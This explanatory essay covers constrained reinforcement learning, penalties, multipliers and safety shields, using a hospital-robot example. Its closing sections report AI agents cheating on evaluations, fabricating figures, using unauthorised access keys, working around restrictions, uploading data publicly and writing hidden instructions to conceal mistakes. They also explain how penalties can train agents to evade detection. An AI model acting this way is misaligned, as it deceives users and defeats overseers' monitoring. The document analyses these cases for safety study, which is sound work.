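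The theorem's guarantee covers only the long run, and it does not ensure that λ or the policy converges. In the deployment procedure λ starts at 0, so if the hospital robot updated λ after every run with η = 1, it would enter the ward on each of its first seven runs. Later it would enter on exactly 1 run in 20, but anyone who knew λ could predict which one. Like the quota of one entry per batch, this does not meet the requirement of a hospital that wants each run to have at most a 5 per cent chance of entry.

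### A changing sequence of rewards

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) places the primal-dual loop in a more general theory. In a convex MDP, the goal is to minimise a convex function of the visit frequencies. The graph of a convex function never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. Special cases include CMDPs, imitating an expert's visit frequencies, and visiting all states as evenly as possible.

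The paper first shows that a single reward isn't enough for some of these goals, such as visiting states evenly, for the same reason as under rule (c).

The solution is a game between two algorithms. In each round, one sets a reward and the other learns a policy for it, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The first algorithm then changes the reward in response to the visit frequencies so far. If both algorithms learn well enough, the average of the visit frequencies over K rounds approaches the optimum, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

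The designer can turn the average into a policy by dividing the averaged frequencies, as in the linear program. For the hospital robot, averaging iterations 22 to 41 gives a policy that takes the short route with probability 0.05 and the long route otherwise. This robot chooses at random on each run, so every run has a 5 per cent chance of entry, unlike with the robot that updates λ after every run. Averaging iterations 1 to 100 would give 11 per cent, because that average includes the early violations, whose effect shrinks only with more iterations.

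The paper's title is fair in one sense, since an algorithm for ordinary rewards can do all the learning. But none of the individual rewards expresses the hospital's cap of 0.05, which appears only in the procedure that chooses the next reward. The designer must also supply that procedure.

### What an average budget allows

A robot that avoids the ward on 999 runs and enters it 50 times on the next stays within a budget of 0.05 entries per run on average.

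The robot can also do harm during training. In the table above, λ first exceeds 6 after seven iterations. If the robot makes 1,000 training runs in each iteration, it enters the ward 7,000 times by then. That is harmless in a simulator, but a hospital couldn't accept it from a real robot. Starting λ at 7 avoids those entries, but the designer would need a rough idea of the right weight beforehand to know to do so.

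A budget of zero rules out violations in the solution, but makes that solution hard to learn. No policy can have a cost below zero, so none can stay strictly under the budget, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' theorem requires. The multiplier λ can never fall, because the measured cost is never below the budget. In the slippery corridor, where the robot slides into the ward on 1 run in 1,000, λ has to reach 6,000 before the long route becomes the better choice. At a step size of η = 1, λ rises by about 0.001 per iteration, so reaching 6,000 takes about 6 million iterations. A step size of 1,000 reduces this to about 6,000 iterations, but a slip in a small batch of runs then raises λ far more than necessary.

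If no policy can meet the budget, λ rises indefinitely, which at least warns the designer. A fixed penalty gives no such warning. When every route carried some risk of entering the ward, a robot with a fixed penalty took the least bad one.

### Limits on probability, tail risk and single runs

A designer who finds a limit on the average cost too lenient can limit other properties of the cost distribution. Suppose the cost is the number of minutes the robot spends in the ward on each run. The table compares three policies under four kinds of limit.

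| Limit | 1 minute on every run | 8 minutes on 10% of runs | 100 minutes on 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 1 minute | met (1) | met (0.8) | met (1) |
| More than 5 minutes on at most 2% of runs | met (0%) | broken (10%) | met (1%) |
| Average of at most 10 minutes over the worst 5% of runs | met (1) | met (8) | broken (20) |
| Never more than 5 minutes | met | broken | broken |

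The second row is a probability limit, also called a chance constraint. It restricts how often the robot goes over 5 minutes but not by how much, so it allows the 100-minute run. The third row limits tail risk, which depends on how large the worst costs are. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst runs that make up a given fraction of all runs. The last row is an almost-sure budget, which a run must meet with probability 1.

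To enforce any of the last three, the agent must track the cost it has accumulated so far in the current run. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds this accumulated cost to the state and lowers the reward when the agent exceeds a limit. The paper applies this method to average costs, probability limits and CVaR, and reports that it beat leading methods on return, constraint enforcement, or both.

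If the state includes the accumulated cost, a probability limit can be written as an expected-cost constraint. The designer assigns a cost of 1 to the first step that takes the total over 5 minutes, and 0 to every other step. The expected cost then equals the probability of going over 5 minutes. The same idea removes the mismatch between rule (c) and a budget of 0.05 entries. If one bit of memory records whether the robot has entered the ward and only the first entry has a cost, a robot that enters twice on 1 run in 20 has an expected cost of 0.05 and stays within the budget.

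CVaR needs one more step, because an average over the worst runs isn't an average over all of them. By a standard formula, the CVaR over the worst 5 per cent is the smallest value, over all thresholds y, of

y + E[amount by which the cost exceeds y] / 0.05.

For the policy in the last column, y = 0 gives 1/0.05 = 20 minutes. If the state includes the running total, the expected excess for any fixed y is again an ordinary expected cost, so an algorithm can search over y as well as over policies.

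Almost-sure budgets resemble the rule that allowed two noisy steps per run. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues in which the state tracks the remaining budget. The agent gets its usual reward while the remaining budget is zero or more, and minus infinity once it is negative. This turns the budget into a ban on steps that would overspend it, and it has the familiar drawbacks of very large penalties.

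The 2026 paper replaces the infinite penalty with bounded changes in a potential that depends on accumulated cost. Potential-based shaping fixes the final potential at zero, but here it depends on the accumulated cost, so the changes add up to a penalty. The paper uses this to bound the total violation, which is a weaker aim than keeping every run within the budget.

A cost can also apply to a whole path without being a sum over its steps. Liu and colleagues give the example of a neural network that takes the path as input and predicts its cost. The usual constraint still applies to the average of this cost over runs.

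### A task with no reward at all

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, set the reward to zero and describe a task entirely through constraints. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels, and had to stand up from random starting poses. They used five kinds of constraint:

- At the final step, each hip angle must be within 0.001 radians of its target, and each knee position within 0.001 metres.
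- The robot must never fall down.
- Its body must never touch the floor.
- No hip joint may turn faster than 2 radians per second.
- The body must end up nearly level.

Each constraint has its own multiplier, so training adjusts the balance between them. The multiplier for not falling settled early, while the one for staying level rose and then fell once the robot had learned to stay level.

In simulation, the researchers compared this with five hand-designed rewards, using only the pose and falling constraints to keep the comparison fair. The robot reached the upright pose when trained with the constraints, but not with any of the five rewards. Using a version trained with all five kinds of constraint, the real robot then stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried, without further training.

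The comparison shows that designing a reward for this task is difficult, but Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that it's impossible. The five rewards used a fixed penalty of 1 for falling, and a more thorough search might have found one that worked. The choice of algorithm also mattered. Of the three other constrained methods, one reached the same final performance more slowly and two failed to learn the task.

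The constraints also didn't hold exactly. With only the pose and falling constraints, the body touched the floor 0.5 per cent of the time. Adding the ban on contact lowered this to 0.1 per cent, but with all five kinds of constraint it was 0.6 per cent, although the permitted level is zero. The other additions worked better. The speed limit reduced the maximum joint speed from 8.9 to 1.1 radians per second, and the constraint on staying level reduced the final tilt from about 4 degrees to less than 0.1. These are averages over only 10 runs.

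Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't suit goals such as walking as fast as possible, which have no natural threshold. With a reward of zero, every policy that satisfies the constraints is equally good. For the hospital robot, "deliver within 12 steps" could be a constraint, but delivering in 10 steps would then count as no better than delivering in 12.

### Is a multiplier only a tuned penalty?

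A sceptic would be partly right to call constrained optimisation ordinary penalty tuning done by a program. At every moment of training, the agent is maximising a reward that includes a penalty, and if the designer freezes the penalty weight λ, the result is a fixed penalty with all its limits. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally, but they acknowledge that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the step size for λ is zero.

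In constrained optimisation, the designer specifies a budget rather than a penalty weight. A hospital manager can understand a budget of 0.05 entries per run, and it stays the same when the weight has to change. If building work lengthens the long route by two steps, the short route's advantage rises from 6 points to 8. Further training then moves λ to around 8, and the robot still averages 0.05 entries. If the designer instead multiplies all the original rewards by 10, λ moves to around 60. With a fixed penalty of 7, the robot would enter the ward on every run in both cases.

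Ramirez and colleagues tested how much tuning each approach needs. In one task, they trained a network that could use at most half of its parameters. Finding a suitable penalty took seven complete training runs, whereas a constrained method needed only one in earlier work they cite. In another task, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. None of the fixed penalties they tried came within a percentage point of that target, but the adjusted multiplier met it for step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude. The step size still needs some care, but unlike a poor penalty, which changes the problem being solved, a poor step size mainly affects how well training solves it.

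They also give an example in which a fixed penalty fails more badly than under rule (c). The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. If the penalty on sin x is below 1, the best choice is π/2, which breaks the limit. If it is above 1, the best choice is 0, which uses none of the allowance. The right answer, arcsin ε, isn't optimal even at a penalty of exactly 1, whereas the 5 per cent policy ties for best at a penalty of 6. The adjusted multiplier found the right answer, but only with a damped update rule that counteracts oscillation.

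In this example, with ε = 0.5, the best single choice gives cos x = 0.87, but choosing x = 0 or x = π/2 with equal probability gives an average cos x of 0.5 and still meets the limit on average. Reinforcement learning agents can randomise in this way, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller for them than for a network that has to give one fixed answer.

The paper also argues that a budget makes the designer more accountable than a penalty weight does. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the rule, but it looks like routine tuning, and the designer may never report the resulting violation rate. Raising a budget from 0.05 to 0.10 openly changes the rule. An inspector can also compare the robot's actual entry rate with the budget, but cannot check that rate against a penalty of 7.

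Ramirez and colleagues don't recommend constraints for everything, because a penalty may suit a mild preference better and constrained problems can be hard to solve. They also warn that a constraint may hold on the training data but fail on new data. If a simulator makes the corridor floor less slippery than it really is, the robot can stay within its budget throughout training and exceed it in the hospital.

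## How can inadmissible steps be blocked before they happen?

Under a penalty or a budget, the robot can still enter the ward during training. If even one entry is unacceptable, the designer can put a filter between the agent and the motors to remove or replace forbidden actions before the robot carries them out. The reward then only has to describe the delivery. A filter can enforce rule (a) without a penalty weight, and rule (b) with one bit of memory. But the designer has to know which transitions are possible, and every action has to pass through the filter.

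### Masking actions

The simplest filter is an action mask. In many agents, a neural network gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual method, which replaces the score of each forbidden action with a huge negative number before the softmax. If four actions have equal scores, each has a probability of one quarter. Masking one raises the probability of each of the other three to one third.

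Huang and Ontañón prove that standard training still works with a mask, because each update follows the correct gradient for the masked policy. The gradient for a masked score is zero, so the agent learns nothing about the forbidden action in that state.

One study tested masking in a simple strategy game, where agents earned points for harvesting resources and most choices of unit were invalid. A random choice of unit was valid 12.5 per cent of the time on the smallest map and 0.3 per cent of the time on the largest. Masked agents averaged a return of 40 on all four map sizes. Agents penalised for invalid choices matched this only on the smallest map, with the best penalty size tried, and never averaged more than 1 on the other maps. Most of them learned to avoid invalid choices but harvested almost nothing.

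When the researchers removed the mask after training, the average return fell to 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest. On the largest map, the agent chose an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps, so it had learned the task without learning which units were valid. Invalid choices did no damage in this game, so the experiment is about learning rather than safety.

Training without a mask also suppresses valid actions, according to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026). A network uses the same internal features in many states, so learning to avoid an action where it is invalid also makes that action less likely in unvisited states where it is valid. A robot that learns not to turn left at the ward door may also turn left less often in corridors it has never tried.

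### Computing a shield

A mask's list of forbidden actions for each state must include more than the steps that might enter the ward. Suppose the robot reaches the slippery corridor by a short slope from the junction. It can't stop or turn back on the slope, and on the slippery floor every action, including braking, carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of sliding into the ward. A mask that forbids only steps that might enter the ward allows the step onto the slope. Once the robot is on the slippery floor, the mask forbids every action, but even switching off the motors might let the robot slide into the ward.

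Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, solve this problem by planning ahead. A car heading for a cliff, they point out, has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. They compute a shield in advance by treating the environment as an opponent that can pick any possible outcome, however unlikely. In a finite environment, the algorithm works like this:

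1. Start with the set W of all permitted states.
2. For each action in each state of W, list every state that might come next.
3. Delete a state from W if every action there might lead outside W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing more is deleted.
5. While the robot is running, allow only actions that are certain to keep it inside W.

For rule (a), W starts as every location except the ward.

| Location | Where the robot might go next | Round in which the algorithm deletes it |
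|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | junction | never |
| Junction | ward, slope or long route, as it chooses | never |
| Slope | slippery floor | 2 |
| Slippery floor | bed or ward, whatever it does | 1 |
| Long route | further along the route, then the bed | never |
| Bed | nowhere, because the run ends | never |

The third round deletes nothing, so the algorithm stops. At the junction, the shield blocks both the ward and the slope. The robot takes the long route for a return of 10.

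The algorithm removes the corridor however small the risk is, so it doesn't use the figure of 1 in 1,000. A penalty, by contrast, has to grow as the risk shrinks.

The remaining states are exactly the viable ones. From a state deleted in round 1, the robot might break the rule on its next step whatever it does. From one deleted in round 2, it might reach a round 1 state, again whatever it does, and so on. A policy that is certain to obey the rule therefore never risks entering a deleted state, so the shield allows every such policy. Every policy that the shield allows also obeys the rule. An agent that maximises the original reward behind the shield therefore finds the best admissible policy. The reward is still needed to make the robot deliver anything, since waiting in the pharmacy is also safe.

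If the long route also carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, the shield allows no delivery at all. The designer can then set a threshold and block an action only if, even with the safest choices afterwards, the risk of an eventual violation exceeds it. A threshold of 1 in 2,000 would allow the long route and still block the corridor. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several thresholds in a slippery grid with lava. However, a threshold for single decisions doesn't limit the total risk. With a threshold of 1 per cent, a robot could cross the corridor 100 times in one run, with a total risk of about 9.5 per cent.

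### Before or after the agent's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or check the agent's choice and replace it only if it is unsafe. The filter in Quint and colleagues' video-game experiments took the second approach, replacing a forbidden action with the agent's next best permitted choice. It looked only one step ahead, which was enough because their rules always left a permitted action.

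Adding a filter only after training can produce a safe but inferior policy. Kalweit and colleagues show this with an example that has two forks. At the first fork, the lower branch leads safely to a return of 2, and the upper branch leads to the second fork. There, one path returns 3 through an unsafe state and the other safely returns 1. An agent trained without the filter takes the upper branch, aiming for 3, but the filter then blocks the unsafe path and the agent gets 1. If the filter also applies to the learning calculation, the upper branch is worth only 1, so the agent takes the lower branch and gets 2.

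### Continuous actions and barrier functions

When actions are continuous, such as a speed or a steering angle, a filter can change an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Mathematicians call this projection onto the safe set. One common way to define the safe actions uses a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. The filter picks the action closest to the agent's choice that satisfies

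h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state),

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative.

Suppose h is the robot's distance from the ward door in metres, α is 0.1 and the robot is 2 metres away. The robot may move at most 0.2 metres closer in the next step. The filter reduces a 0.5-metre move towards the door to 0.2 metres and leaves a 0.1-metre move unchanged. The limit shrinks as the robot gets closer, so the robot never reaches the door.

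This choice of h assumes that the robot can stop at once. If it has momentum, h also has to account for the stopping distance, for example

h = distance − speed² / (2 × braking rate).

With a braking rate of 0.5 metres per second squared, a robot 1 metre from the door at 0.6 metres per second has h = 0.64. At 1.2 metres per second, h is −0.44, so the robot can no longer stop before the door. Like the slope, this is a permitted state that isn't viable. Finding a suitable h is harder for more complicated machines, because at least one available action must always satisfy the condition.

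*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a 2019 method by Cheng, Orosz and colleagues that uses barrier functions for continuous control. Quint and colleagues mention two similar filters from 2018, one of which corrects a robot arm's actions.

Projection also solves the corner-cutting problem, where every finite penalty failed. The only safe choice in that problem is not to cut the corner, and the filter replaces every other choice with that one.

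### Memory, and the cap that a filter can't see

For rule (b), the designer runs the same algorithm on pairs of a location and the bit that records whether the robot has visited the disinfecting station. W excludes the pair of the ward and bit 0. At the junction, the shield blocks the move into the ward until the robot has visited the station, so the best remaining route goes through the station.

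Blocking steps in advance works for what Alshiekh and colleagues call safety specifications, which are rules that a path can break only at a definite point. One of their examples requires a valve to stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. "The robot must eventually dock" is a safety specification only if it has a deadline.

For rule (d), W starts as the set of states from which the robot can reach the charger. A program can calculate this set from each building's plan, so the shield blocks the passage where the door locks and allows it where the door opens both ways.

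A filter that looks only at the current run can't apply rule (c) by always blocking the ward, which denies the robot its 5 per cent allowance, or by always allowing it, which lets the robot enter every time. The filter can instead make a random draw before each run and open the ward with probability 0.05. The robot then enters on at most 5 per cent of runs whatever the agent does, even during training. If the agent can see the result, it can take the short route whenever the ward is open and average 10.3 points. The designer doesn't need to know that the short route gains 6 points. The filter must make only one draw per run, because otherwise the robot could keep returning to the junction until the ward opened.

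The filter could also count entries across runs and block any that would push the rate above 1 in 20. Like the earlier quota, this makes entries predictable to anyone who knows the count.

### Runtime checks for software agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools, for example to query a database, send an email or place an order. A program can check each call before it runs, much as a shield checks a robot's next step. For robots controlled by such agents, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes a similar layer that decides whether each action may proceed and can interrupt actions already under way.

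Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that such checks must consider the path so far. Reading a confidential database and sending an external email may each be harmless, but sending the email after reading the database may leak data. Ordinary access control misses this because it checks only the agent's identity and the type of action. Instructions in a prompt make violations less likely but can't rule them out.

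They represent each rule as a function with four inputs: the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed next step and a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the step breaks the rule. One of their rules, which has the same form as rule (b), blocks access to personal data until a classification check appears in the path. The program can check each step using a few stored values, such as whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole path.

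If the rules give probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, the combined score is

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

Depending on the score, the program lets the step through, pauses to give the agent a hint or ask a person, or ends the task. Three rules that each give 0.1 produce a score of 0.27, which is the true probability of a violation only if the three risks are independent. If all three rules respond to the same danger, the true probability could still be 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can together block an action that no single rule would block.

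They also propose an expected-cost budget for the whole organisation, but it counts only the score at the last step of each task. As written, it would miss an agent that emails moderately sensitive data to an outsider and then finishes with a harmless step. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its example implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with. The implementation treats scores as indicators of severity because nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violations.

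### SARC's procurement simulation

Besanson's SARC framework, which includes the counterexample about finite penalties, has four enforcement points. A gate checks each action before it starts, a monitor can interrupt it while it runs, and an auditor checks the result before the next step. Any of them can send a case to a router, which passes it to a person. Hard constraints belong at the gate, or at the monitor if the action unfolds gradually. If a person can't respond before an action becomes irreversible, the system refuses the action.

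Besanson tested the design in a simulation with 1,000 purchase orders per run and 50 random seeds. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, first-time suppliers needed a review, and the system was supposed to slow down when 24-hour spending reached €475,000. The agent's reward was the total amount spent, chosen to encourage violations. The table gives averages per run.

| System | Large orders without approval | Times over the spending limit | New suppliers without review | Cases sent to a person |
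|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit after the event | 26.8 | 950 | 132 | 0 |
| Text filter on outputs | 19.4 | 947 | 133 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow rule | 0 | 936 | 129 | 0 |
| General rule engine | 0 | 937 | 0 | 134 |
| SARC | 0 | 99 | 0 | 160 |

Besanson, SARC's author, designed and ran the synthetic simulation, and many of the results follow from the set-up. The text filter blocks about a quarter of the unapproved large orders because Besanson assumed it would. A single fixed rule also stops all of them. SARC stays within the spending limit more often because it is the only system with a response that slows spending, and Besanson says a rule engine with the same response would probably do similarly well. SARC also sends about one order in six to a person, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers under time pressure may approve actions without properly checking them.

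Those zeros hold only if the checks never fail. When Besanson made the check miss 10 per cent of violations and the enforcement fail 5 per cent of the time, SARC let through 3.7 unapproved large orders per run. We can predict roughly this number without a simulation, since 26.8 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) is about 3.9.

Besanson concludes that the remaining violations depend on enforcement errors "rather than" on the number of opportunities for violation. By the same arithmetic, they appear to depend on both. If the number of large orders doubled, the number that got past enforcement would double too. The test varied only the error rates, so it couldn't have shown this.

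### Testing whole policies before they act

In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) proposes simulating a policy many times before letting it act. The policy is admissible if its estimated probability of violation and its tail risk, measured by CVaR, are both below thresholds that the organisation sets. The system picks the admissible policy with the highest expected utility. If no policy is admissible, it refers the decision to a person or abandons the action. The test applies to the policy's whole distribution of outcomes, so it suits rule (c) better than a check on single steps does.

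In Duffey's example, conditions start normal and have a 2 per cent chance of turning bad permanently at each of 20 steps. While conditions are normal, an aggressive policy earns 1.2 per step and a cautious one earns 1.0. In bad conditions both lose 2 per step, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 when they begin. A total of −40 or lower is a violation. In 200,000 simulated runs, the violation rate was 7.8 per cent for the aggressive policy and 2.0 per cent for the cautious one.

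The example shows that policies with similar averages can have very different risks. But the cautious policy also had the higher average, 8.87 against 8.75, so the thresholds didn't change which policy was chosen. Duffey describes another case where they do, but gives no figures for it.

Simulation can't replace a shield for a hard constraint. If the robot slips into the ward on one run in a million, 200,000 simulated runs have about an 82 per cent chance of showing no slip. Duffey also stresses that all the results depend on the scenarios the simulator generates.

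### What a filter depends on

A shield needs a model of the environment, which the designer may not have, but Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a coarse model is enough. It must include every transition that can occur, but not the transition probabilities or details irrelevant to the rule. For the hospital robot, the model needs doors, slopes and floors, but not the timing of deliveries. If the model leaves out the side door, however, the shield allows the slippery corridor, and if it wrongly shows a door from the long route into the ward, the shield may block every delivery.

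*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* generates the model automatically and computes the shield once before training, but its environments are computer programs. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) studies shields for environments whose workings the designer can't inspect. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites further work on adaptive and learned shields. A model learned only from experience can miss a rare slip that nobody has seen, unless the designer adds cautious assumptions.

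Even with a good model, the check may misclassify an action. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression* notes that existing methods for eliminating actions don't quantify the consequences of such errors. Besanson recommends testing the checks and adding redundant ones. Two independent checks that each miss 10 per cent of violations together miss 1 per cent, but if they rely on the same faulty sensor, the second adds little. Switching to a penalty doesn't avoid the problem, because a penalty also depends on detecting violations, but a sensor can confirm that the robot has entered the ward more easily than a model can predict that it might.

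An action may also bypass the check. An agent that can write code might call a tool directly, and Kaptein and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the system's architecture sends every action through the check. The usual remedy is to put the check somewhere the agent can't change, such as inside the tool or at a network gateway, and to block all actions if the check stops working. This doesn't help if an agent finds a series of permitted steps that defeats the purpose of the rule. For example, it could split a €60,000 order into two of €30,000. The designer can close that gap by checking the total ordered from each supplier, but only if they anticipate the problem.

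Finally, an agent trained with a filter may not have learned the rule that the filter enforces. When Quint and colleagues removed their filter after training, violations often returned, although in *Breakout* the agents still rarely made four moves in a row in the same direction. The simplest solution is to keep the filter on after training, as Alshiekh and colleagues intend.

If the robot might have to work without its filter, the designer can subtract a small penalty from the reward whenever the filter overrides the agent. Trying the ward door gains nothing while the filter is on, so even a penalty of 0.1 makes choosing the long route straight away the better option. But if the robot keeps learning after the designer removes the filter, it can discover that the ward route now returns 15.9 even if the penalty still applies.

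## Do these limits appear in language-model agents?

A language-model agent also follows a path. If a user asks it to fix a program, it may read files, run commands and call outside services hundreds of times before it returns a result. Developers often train such agents with a reward that depends only on the result, so a successful agent receives the same reward whether it followed its instructions or ignored them. If ignoring them makes success more likely, an agent that does so receives more reward on average.

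In 2026, OpenAI and outside testers reported many cases of agents breaking the rules of their tasks. The theory predicts this behaviour under such a reward, but other explanations also fit many of the cases.

### Rewards for the result alone

In a typical set-up, a program checks the finished work and gives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, describe how a common training method, GRPO, uses these rewards. The agent attempts the same task several times, and run i gets the score

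Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

GRPO gives this score to every step of the run. Training then makes those steps more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a coding task is too hard for the agent. In six of eight runs it tries honestly and fails, and in the other two it finds the hidden tests and copies the answers. The table shows what happens if a grader recognises both cheating runs and subtracts a penalty M from their reward.

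| Penalty M | Reward for cheating | Score of each step in the cheating runs | Score of each step in the honest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

With no penalty, training encourages the agent to open the hidden tests and discourages honest work. A penalty of 1 cancels the reward for passing, so all eight runs tie and the agent learns nothing from them. A penalty of 2 reverses the scores, and a penalty of 200 gives the same scores as 2 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards.

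### Authorised scope as a rule about paths

"Stay within what you were authorised to do" is a path admissibility criterion, because two runs can produce the same correct result even if only one stayed within its permissions. The rule often depends on history, as rule (b) does. For example, an agent may be allowed to send a file to an outside service only after the user approves it.

A language model usually needs no extra bit of memory for this, since its input includes the conversation so far, with the user's instructions and approvals. On a long run, however, the record can become too long for the model to read at once, so the agent writes a summary and continues from that. If the summary leaves out a restriction, the agent no longer has the information it needs to comply, like a hospital robot that has lost the bit for the disinfecting station.

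OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. It also describes an agent that was told to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only to the company's Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The agent followed those instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access. Its result was a real improvement, so a grader that looked only at the result would have had no reason to mark it down.

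### METR's three figures

The same distinction arose when METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, measured the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

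The estimated time horizon depends heavily on what METR does with those runs.

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first row uses METR's standard method, which counts a run as a success only if the agent finished the task by an admissible path. The middle row estimates how often the agent succeeds when it doesn't cheat. The last row ignores admissibility, as does a reward based only on the result.

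To see how the figures can differ so much, suppose an agent attempts one task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if we discard those runs and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the agent's 50 per cent horizon under the first treatment and within it under the other two. If the agent cheats on all ten attempts, discarding them leaves no data, as happened to METR on several of the informative long tasks.

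METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate partly reflects the test. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions. The measurement shows that the scoring rule matters a great deal for this model, but not why the model cheats.

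### Penalties and imperfect detection

The hospital can monitor the ward door with a camera, but a language-model agent can break a rule in many ways that a grader may not recognise. A penalty of size M applies only when the grader detects the violation, so the expected penalty is M times the probability of detection.

Suppose cheating always passes the tests, honest work passes with probability h, and the grader detects cheating with probability p. Cheating returns 1 − pM on average and honest work returns h. Honest work is better only if

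M > (1 − h) / p.

This is the earlier threshold (B − A)/n, counting only detected violations. If h is 0.05, the penalty must exceed 0.95 when the grader detects every violation, 9.5 when it detects one in ten, and 95 when it detects one in a hundred. No finite penalty is enough for a kind of violation that the grader never detects.

METR's standard scoring, used as a reward, would amount to a penalty of 1 for detected cheating. An agent would then get a higher expected reward by cheating whenever its chance of honest success was below its chance of escaping detection. With a 90 per cent detection rate, it would do so on every task where honest work succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time.

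A large penalty can also train the agent to avoid detection. Suppose the grader detects only one of the two cheating runs among the same eight and subtracts 20. GRPO then gives the detected run a score of −2.64, the undetected one +0.51 and each honest run +0.35. Training discourages what the two cheating runs have in common, but it also encourages whatever distinguishes the undetected one. The agent can reduce its expected penalty either by cheating less or by being caught less, and the grader's records look the same in both cases.

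METR therefore warns that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, they may have learned to evade detection. It approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. If a grader penalised the model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model could avoid the penalty by cheating without writing down the plan, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less useful.

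Graders can also penalise honest work by mistake. Suppose honest work succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and the grader detects 5 per cent of cheating but wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest runs. If each flagged run incurs a penalty M, the expected return is 0.3 − 0.02M for honest work, 1 − 0.05M for cheating and 0 for doing nothing. Honest work beats cheating only if M is above about 23, but any penalty above 15 makes it worse than doing nothing, so no penalty makes honest work the best choice. If the grader detected 10 per cent of cheating, any penalty between 8.75 and 15 would make honest work the best choice.

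### What OpenAI reported, and what caused it

In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving agents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, one agent used an access key without authorisation while looking for earnings figures for a California county. It couldn't retrieve the figures, so it made some up and presented them as data from the requested source. Another had already found the right answer to a question about lakes, but uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file.

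A reward for complete, well-sourced answers could produce both kinds of behaviour. But OpenAI's own explanations differ from case to case:

- During training, some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote summaries that told their continuations to hide mistakes from the user. OpenAI believes that misleading answers had earned higher rewards in training, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı* reports.
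- An unreleased model added instructions unrelated to its task to 27 summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI saw no obvious reward advantage that would explain this, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.
- Agents working together on a spreadsheet uploaded it to a public service because they couldn't open each other's files. OpenAI says that a faulty file set-up contributed.

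The first case is the best evidence that a reward encouraged inadmissible paths, although it rests on OpenAI's own assessment. The monitoring system found such instructions in 2.15 per cent of the summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol's training and in 0.27 per cent of those from the training of its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The six reports don't show how common such behaviour is overall, and Mediafax notes that OpenAI presents them only as individual cases.

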